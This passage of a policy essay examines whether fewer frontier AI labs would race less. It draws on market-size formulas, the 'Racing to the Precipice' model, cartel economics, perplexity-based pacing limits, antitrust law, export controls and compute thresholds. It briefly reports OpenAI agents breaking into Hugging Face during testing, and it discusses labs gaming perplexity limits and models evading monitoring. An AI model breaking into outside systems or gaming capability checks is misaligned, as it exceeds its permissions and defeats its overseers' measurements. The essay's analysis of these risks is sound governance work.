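| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure | Very few |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs with enough capital | Few |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Private data and expertise in one field | Many, each strong in its field |

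Adjusted for price competition, the formula is N = √(φS/F), where a lower φ means harsher competition. Suppose buyers spend $600 billion a year and each lab must spend $30 billion to compete. With moderate competition (φ = 1), which fits the Big AI scenario, the market can support four labs. If models are interchangeable and φ falls to ¼, it can support only two. The crude-oil scenario could therefore leave fewer labs than Big AI, even though each would have less power over prices.

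Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the labs' current valuations. Investors seem to expect something like it, since OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Competing at the frontier takes a lot of capital today, so Big AI and Brent Crude AI are the closest descriptions. Prices on the OpenRouter marketplace support Big AI, because customers there pay several times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. But that gap doesn't show whether closed models differ from each other. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models keep trading first place and could still become interchangeable, as in Brent Crude AI.

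### Do customers want more than one model?

Using several models is easier than using several foundries, because each foundry requires a separate chip design. A company can often send the same request to two models and compare the answers, although it may have to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests before switching.

Customers might use a second model because it is better at some tasks or because they want a backup. If it is better at some tasks, each lab has sales that its rivals can't easily take, so the market can support more labs. A backup also brings a second lab some revenue, but it lets the customer bargain down the prices of both models.

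Some evidence suggests that customers mix models. Gupta's application companies build on both American and Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, open models handle most of the volume but closed models account for most of the spending, which suggests that buyers use expensive models for difficult work and cheap ones for the rest. But OpenRouter is designed to offer many models, so its customers are probably more willing to mix them than most businesses are. More customers also buy through cloud marketplaces, where alternatives are readily available, but this growth doesn't show that they use those alternatives.

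By a rough calculation, if buyers spent a fifth of a $200 billion market on a second supplier, those suppliers would receive $40 billion a year. If serving the customers took half of that, the remaining $20 billion would fund one more lab with Anthropic's research budget, provided that all the buyers chose the same second supplier. If the money were split among five labs, each would get $4 billion, which is enough to fund a follower but too little for a leading lab.

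### If the money stops

The formula assumes that a lab can raise money whenever its future sales would cover its costs, but in a financial panic it can't. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railroads went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of the economy, according to the historian Liaquat Ahamed in *Fortune* (2026). The bank of Jay Cooke, a leading railroad financier, failed in 1873. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt, and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, 2026). The track remained, and financiers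 such as J.P. Morgan reorganised the bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage (Princeton CITP, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*).

AI spending is large enough for a comparison with the railroads to be reasonable. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion, which is a little over 2 percent of American output and less than half the railroads' peak share. But Tiarsmith reports that a Brookings Institution paper projects that AI's share will exceed the railroads' peak.

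Until recently, the large technology companies paid for most of this from profits, which made a railroad-style collapse look unlikely, but they now borrow heavily. West (2026) described this shift in testimony to the US Senate and warned that cash would cover only about half of the planned investment through 2028. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more*, an opinion article, gives a figure of about $570 billion of debt financing in 2026. That would be four-fifths of the year's capital spending, a higher share than West's testimony implies, so it may include borrowing for other purposes.

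November 2026 was a small test of the labs' access to money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and by 20 November the company's shares had fallen more than 29 percent since the end of October (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026)). Anthropic still listed its shares on 19 November at $83, above the range it had first proposed, and they closed about 17 percent higher that day, while the main American indexes fell around 2 percent, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*. Investors were still willing to finance a leading lab, though they might have been less willing to finance a smaller one.

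### Which labs could outlast a halt in investment?

Google and Meta could last longest, because they earn large profits from advertising. Shareholders could press them to cut AI spending, but the companies could shrink their labs without closing them.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Without any revenue, the $131 billion would cover Anthropic's committed payments for about 22 months at the next year's rate of $69.8 billion. If Anthropic sold the 801 million shares it had planned to, the listing added about $66 billion, which would extend this to nearly three years. But payments grow in later years, and funding that depends on revenue targets could disappear just when Anthropic needed it.

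Anthropic's suppliers have also agreed to wait for some of their money. Rijo reports that Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would become about $1.56 billion after five years. Deferring rent helps Anthropic survive a short crisis but leaves it with a larger debt afterwards.

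OpenAI depends more on new money. It expects to use up $85 billion over 2026 and 2027. The $110 billion it announced in February would cover that only if revenue grows as planned. At the rate expected for 2027, the $11 billion it reportedly raised in November would last a little over three months. OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms of most of its computing contracts, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it could cut costs.

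xAI can rely on SpaceX, but SpaceX's rent comes partly from Anthropic, which can end their main deal with 90 days' notice. A bust could therefore hurt both labs at once. Z.ai, which spent nearly seven times its revenue on research compute in early 2025, would probably have to cut back sooner, as would start-ups with few sales.

Suppliers would have strong reasons to prevent a large lab from failing. In AIStockWire's tally, OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion of contracts. Oracle might accept later payment, or take shares instead of cash, to keep such a customer open. If many suppliers did this, a bust could leave them owning the labs, as the railroad failures gave financiers control of the railroads. There might then be as many labs as before, but with less independence.

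If a lab failed, its widely downloaded open-weight models would remain available to everyone, and Princeton CITP suggests that such models could support new work after a bust. Cheap second-hand computing would also help newcomers, though chips lose their value much faster than railroad track. Princeton CITP still doubts that the benefits would spread as widely as in past booms, because a few companies control so much of the infrastructure. A bust could be an opportunity for followers, but newcomers would find it much harder to reach the frontier if the few surviving leaders had also bought their rivals' data centres.

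### What governments can keep alive

A government can finance a lab after private investors have given up, as Abu Dhabi did for GlobalFoundries. Matching a leader would be expensive, since OpenAI's research compute for 2026 costs about $30 billion, twice the total public money Japan has put into Rapidus. Many governments could afford a tenth of that, $3 billion a year, and a lab with that budget might stay about eight months behind the leaders if it had access to their methods.

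Chinese labs come closest to showing that this is possible, since their best models trail the American ones by an average of seven months. But it is hard to tell how much the state contributed to their success. The leading Chinese developers are private companies. Alibaba can fund its lab from its other businesses, and Z.ai and MiniMax have raised money on the stock market. Government support for domestic chipmaking may matter more in the long run, because American export controls limit which chips Chinese labs can buy, however much money they have.

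Gulf states have the money but have not produced a frontier lab. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute was already well behind the leader in 2024. Gulf money may do more to keep American labs at the frontier than to build one in the Gulf. Fortune notes that investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise capital easily from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds.

Europe's best-known lab, Mistral, was about 20 months behind the leader in September. Gahntz does not think Europe needs a frontier lab in every scenario. If models become cheap and interchangeable, European companies can build on other countries' models, though they would still depend on foreign clouds and chips. Specialised models would suit Europe best, because its industries hold valuable data. Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in most scenarios, such as making it easier to switch clouds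 and using government purchases to support alternatives to the largest suppliers. These would cost far less than a national frontier lab and would make cloud companies behave more like neutral foundries.

The US government could also become an owner, as it did at Intel. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma opposes government stakes in leading AI companies because they would inflate the bubble and weaken market discipline. A stake could save a lab in a bust, but if the government backed only the leaders, their smaller rivals would face the bust without that help.

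## Would fewer labs race less?

Fewer labs might compete less fiercely, and a lab under less pressure might take more care over safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. In most cases, labs in the model take more care when there are fewer of them, but the gap between the best two labs can matter more than the number of labs.

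### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

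A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill matters more compared with cutting corners when μ is larger. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive when μ is 0.5 but rarely matters when μ is 10.

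Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, e is 0.5, and the best team is 0.25 ahead of the second. If the leader chooses s = 0.5, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.25, and its expected payoff is then just under 0.25. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also comes to 0.25. Undercutting gains it nothing. At any higher level of safety the leader would invite a challenge, so it stays at 0.5. In general, the leader's safety is

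s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ (delta) is the gap between the best two teams.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams take more care. If nobody knows any capability, all teams choose s = μ/(en). With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The table applies the model's formulas to two and five teams.

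| μ | Enmity e | Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and always falls when there is less enmity between them. But when μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When μ is that high and no team knows even its own capability, every team chooses complete safety, so adding teams makes no difference.

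Knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the risk, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. But it can reduce the risk when both μ and e are low. For example, with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when all capabilities are public.

The number of teams does not appear in the formula for the leader's safety, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams. It matters in this model only because that gap tends to be smaller when there are more teams, averaging μ/(n + 1). Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.2, and e = 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 if the third team drops out. If the second team drops out instead, the gap grows to 0.6, which is large enough for the leader to choose complete safety.

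### Close races and secure leads

Economists reach a similar result in models of patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Firms often try hardest when they are level, and a firm with a secure lead can slow down. In some of these models, adding rivals makes each firm spend less, because each has a smaller chance of winning.

The gap between labs affects how much they gain from racing. In a simple example, two labs compete to finish first and win $10 billion, and luck makes each lab equally likely to finish at any point in a 12-month window. Either can spend $500 million to finish a month sooner. If they are level, the extra month raises a lab's chance of winning from 50 to 58 percent, which is worth $800 million, so both pay and their chances return to 50 percent. If one lab is six months ahead, the month is worth only about $380 million to the leader and $450 million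 to the follower, so neither pays. A lab can also save a month by skipping safety tests, and it likewise gains more from doing so when the labs are level.

However, a leader with a secure lead may still have a reason to keep racing. If it makes large profits because it has no close rival, it may lose more by being caught than the follower would gain by catching up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been trading first place in late 2026, with most of their rivals several months behind. If all those rivals quit, the two leaders would still be racing each other, but if one of the leaders quit, the other would be several months ahead. On this reasoning, going from ten labs to two could slow the race less than losing one of the leaders.

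The precipice model leaves out accidents at labs that don't win. During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Every lab that trains powerful models adds some risk of this kind, so having fewer followers could make AI safer without slowing the leaders.

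### How the pace of chipmaking changed

Chipmaking shows how an industry's pace changes as firms leave, though rushing a chip node risked only its maker's profits. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a roadmap to make nodes arrive sooner and help American chipmakers compete. A node needs new lithography, materials and design software at the same time, and the roadmap coordinated their development. Flamm concludes that the roadmap apparently worked, because the interval fell to two years and stayed there for over a decade. If each node halves the cost of a transistor, the shorter interval makes that cost fall by almost 30 percent a year instead of 21.

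Rivalry helped too. In 1991, Intel was three years behind the makers of memory chips. It caught up in 1997 by adopting a new node every two years while they still took three.

The pace of new chip nodes hardly changed at first as competitors left. Between 2001 and 2014, WikiChip's count of leading-edge companies fell from 27 to six, while a new node arrived about every 26 months. The slowdown came later. Intel introduced its 14nm process in 2014, and in early 2018 it still did not expect 10nm products before the end of that year. TSMC kept naming a new node every two years until 2020, but Flamm reports that many in the industry believed TSMC's 10nm process was only half a step beyond Intel's 14nm. Since 2020, new nodes have taken about three years each.

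Intel had almost no competition from AMD by 2015, so its slowdown fits the idea that a leader without rivals relaxes. But the work had also become physically harder. Chipmakers were printing features far smaller than the 193-nanometre wavelength of the light they used, so they had to expose some layers several times, with more chances of error. The industry had also kept costs down by moving to larger wafers, but the next size, expected with the 22nm generation of chips, never arrived. We can't know how much faster Intel would have moved with a strong rival.

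### Agreeing to slow down

The roadmap was an agreement among competitors to go faster, while many people at AI labs now want an agreement to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains that they want help because a lab that slows down alone falls behind, even though every lab may prefer that all of them slow down.

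A lab can still pause briefly by itself. OpenAI stopped some of its work on the Astra model in August, then released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the pause possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model over cyber concerns. Around the time of the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

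Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab and check that it keeps its commitments. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

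The economics of cartels suggests that fewer labs would find it easier to keep such an agreement. Suppose N labs divide the industry's profit equally while all of them keep to it. A lab that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit until the others notice, and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N,

where δ (delta again, in lower case) is what a dollar is worth today if it arrives only after the time it takes to detect a breach. Two labs need δ to be at least 0.5, and ten need 0.9. If labs discount the future by 20 percent a year, an agreement between two can survive nearly four years of undetected cheating, but one among ten can survive only seven months.

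The time allowed for detecting a breach is much shorter if the labs also see a 50% chance each year that the contest will end, and future profits with it. Two labs then have to detect a breach within about nine and a half months, and ten labs within six weeks. Good inspection can therefore make up for a larger number of labs. But neither good inspection nor a small number of labs is enough if a short breach gives one lab a lead that its rivals can never close, because the threat to end the agreement would then not deter a breach.

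### What would the limit measure?

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A lab would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

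Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. Labs would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70.

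*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that labs' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100 units. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the first has an error of 1.0 per token and the second 0.71. The second looks much closer to the limit although it is no better. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference.

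Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own figures but argued that perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

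Kaplan also expects labs to shift their spending to reinforcement learning if pretraining alone is limited. Reinforcement learning may be the riskier stage, since Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Labs could also deliberately make their models' perplexity look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and would combine it with other limits.

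Any common limit requires labs to reveal how far they have progressed. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the precipice model, such knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust, and labs that can't verify one another's progress have little reason to sign an agreement.

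### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

NPR's Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics say a slowdown would consolidate the frontier labs' power just as others are trying to catch up. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is calling for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, is winning and preparing to sell shares. That is a good reason not to trust Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't settle who would gain from them.

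Whether a limit on AI development would preserve the leaders' advantage depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on capability stops the leaders first. A lab six months behind could reach the same ceiling within six months, and more cheaply, because an existing level of capability gets cheaper to match over time, so the leaders would lose most of their advantage. A limit on the speed of progress would preserve every lab's place if it applied to all of them equally. Amodei wants pacing to let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead, which fits a speed limit better than a ceiling. Expensive tests before each release could favour large labs under either kind of limit.

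A ceiling also has a drawback that the critics tend to overlook. Several labs may be level at the old limit when they agree to raise it. By the formula s = Δ/e, starting level is the most dangerous way to resume the race, unless the agreement also governs how fast the labs may advance next.

### Why competition law stands in the way

An agreement between labs to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing a justification, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could look like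 such an agreement, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but rivals can keep working. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test still stops another's work. A formal pact among the labs carries the greatest legal risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible are also the evidence a prosecutor would use to prove that an agreement existed.

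Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but finding out would take years of litigation and could leave a lab paying triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal authorities chose not to.

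Felstead suggests that federal agencies explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. A law requiring labs to stop at specified thresholds would be a cleaner solution, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for one "a ruse".

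Consolidation would change this legal problem without removing it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and labs that merged could slow down without an agreement between them, but competition authorities could block the merger. If only two labs remained, they would find an agreement easier to keep than ten would, but regulators would be more suspicious of it because of the labs' larger share of the market.

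### The rivalry with China

A merger or agreement among American labs would leave out Chinese developers, whose best models trail by about seven months on average. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai infer that both the United States and China would have to take part.

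The precipice model gives all teams the same enmity, but its reasoning extends to rivals that differ. The leader has to keep its safety low enough that no rival gains by undercutting it, so the rival with the lowest Δ/e (its capability gap divided by its enmity) sets the limit. Suppose an American leader has an American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival 0.35 behind with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.2. If the two American labs merge and their capability doesn't change, the Chinese lab sets the limit and safety rises only to 0.35. If better relations between the countries then halved the enmity to 0.5, safety would rise to 0.7, the same as if the gap had doubled.

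A slowdown in America alone would also reduce its lead over China. If American labs worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs kept their old pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs would have less to copy from American ones.

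## Would safety rules have more grip on fewer labs?

Labs may not lawfully agree among themselves to slow down, but a law can require them to, and a government should find that law easier to enforce on three labs than on ten. Inspections need people who can find the flaws in a frontier lab's tests. Such people are scarce, and the labs want to hire them too. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Placing a team of that size at each of the ten companies within a year of the frontier would take 60 evaluators, compared with 18 for three labs.

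Large training runs are also hard to hide. At the chip speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek-R1, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 79 million chip-hours. To finish in three months, a lab would need about 37,000 chips and 50 megawatts of power. The chip seller, the data centre's owner and the electricity supplier would all know about a site of that size. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a tenth as many chips to finish in the same time, so a regulator could more easily overlook it.

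However, fewer labs give a regulator less to compare. If one lab claims that a safety test is impossible, the regulator can point to another lab that runs it. Comparing incident rates, staffing and delays before release is also more informative across ten labs than across two, which may both overlook the same risks.

### How export controls used the chip bottleneck

Chipmaking is a test of how much control a government gains when an industry has few suppliers. American export rules cover some products made abroad if their makers use American technology. Nearly every advanced fab uses American machines or design software, so the United States can restrict what a foreign foundry sells and to whom.

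In May 2020 the US Commerce Department applied this rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which designed its own advanced chips. TSMC manufactured the most advanced ones, and no Chinese foundry could match it. TSMC complied and stopped supplying Huawei that September, which was enough to cut Huawei off from leading-edge chipmaking even though only one company had complied.

ASML was an even narrower bottleneck because it alone made the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest nodes need. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship one of them to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of many chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan, home to most of the other important toolmakers outside America, added their own controls in 2023.

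The controls delayed Chinese chipmaking but did not stop it. SMIC developed a 7nm process with older lithography machines, and Huawei sold a phone with a chip made with that process in August 2023. TSMC had introduced its own 7nm process five years earlier.

The rules themselves allowed some of the leaks. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips, to stay just inside the 2022 limits, and sold it in China until the US government tightened them a year later. The Dutch controls took effect in stages, which gave Chinese fabs time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

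Other leaks came through intermediaries. In 2024 investigators found that a Huawei AI processor contained parts TSMC had made for a different Chinese customer. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

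The controls therefore worked best where one or two companies supplied everyone, and leaked where goods passed through many resellers. That only partly supports the case for fewer labs. ASML's most advanced machines have had no rival for years, while a leading AI model usually has rivals within six or seven months. AI models, unlike lithography machines, can also be copied over the internet. And export controls require little of a supplier beyond refusing a sale, but a safety rule has to change how a lab trains, tests and guards its models, which is much harder to check than a shipment.

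### The rules in late 2026

The main rules for frontier labs differ in whom they cover and in what happens to a lab that ignores them.

| Measure | Applies to | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
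| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US pre-release testing framework | The most advanced models | Give the government access before release | Officially voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, internal checks on them, an outside evaluator, board oversight | None |

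The EU threshold is a presumption that a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The maximum European fine would be about $1.5 billion on Anthropic's estimated revenue for 2026. California's maximum for one violation equals roughly ten minutes of that revenue, so SB 53 depends more on publicity than on fines.

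The federal rules are harder to describe because so little of them is public. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and the government share information about software vulnerabilities, and called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have required licences without an existing or new statute authorising them.

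Within days, the administration found another way, forcing Anthropic on 12 June to pull its two most powerful models from the market, as Lee reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The Commerce Department did this with export controls, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The government thus used a tool for controlling chips and machines to control access to a model. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

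OpenAI accepted limits without such an order. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure and that the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had expected the voluntary scheme to become compulsory approval in practice, and concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it had been right.

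The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare reports that the June order envisaged government access up to 30 days before release, which is a long time when the median leading model has held the lead for seven weeks. If every American lab waits equally long, their ranking doesn't change, but foreign rivals gain up to a month. They gain less if the government tests a model while its developer is still testing it.

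These events are the best evidence that concentration gives a government control over AI. Because two companies led the field, Washington gained a say over who could use the best models by pressuring just those two, without a new law. But a lab can't learn from this kind of control what it has to do to be safe. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, which leaves other companies to guess what is required of them.

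On 29 September the heads of five American labs and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

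The leaders of the American frontier AI companies could all meet at one table, which would have been impossible in an industry of 25 firms. But of the ten companies within a year of the leader in September, only five signed. The other five were Thinking Machines and four Chinese developers.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Regulators like them because developers can calculate training compute before a model exists and its abilities are known. The EU and California use fixed thresholds. A relative threshold would move with the frontier and cover, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one.

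Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind would cover. They projected that the total computing available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 30–40 percent of it to training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

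| Year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, while the last counts only the models released that year. The number of new models above the fixed thresholds still rises each year. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. The forecasts are very uncertain, and the 90 percent ranges for the 2028 totals are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

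A regulator's workload can therefore grow even while the number of frontier labs falls. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $12–24 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $120–240 million. If computing gets 25 percent cheaper each year, both costs fall by more than 40 percent in two years. A company that has stopped trying to match the leaders can still cross a regulatory threshold with its next model.

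The forecasts count models, not developers, and one company can release several. They also don't show that more companies will reach the frontier, because Kumar and Manning assumed that more would when they set the size of the largest runs. They cited Inflection as one of the newcomers, though Microsoft had hired most of its staff a year earlier. If fewer labs train the largest models, the number of models a relative threshold covers could fall below 15.

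The number of companies the law covers also differs from these counts. For example, European law does not apply to a model offered only in China, but a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on a developer's duties.

Fixed thresholds can also miss dangerous models. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a developer can match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The new model could have the same dangerous ability but fall below the threshold, while the regulator spends its time on many unremarkable models above it.

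A relative threshold keeps the workload steady, but it exempts older levels of ability from the rules. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a run the size of today's largest falls outside a tenfold window in about 17 months. That makes sense if the main worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models. It makes less sense for help with biological weapons, which is just as dangerous from a follower's model as from the leader's. A developer might also not know whether a relative rule applied to it, because that would depend on a rival's secret training run.

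The Commission can change the European threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. A regulator could also use a fixed threshold for known dangers and a relative one to decide which labs need permanent inspectors.

### Compliance as a fixed cost

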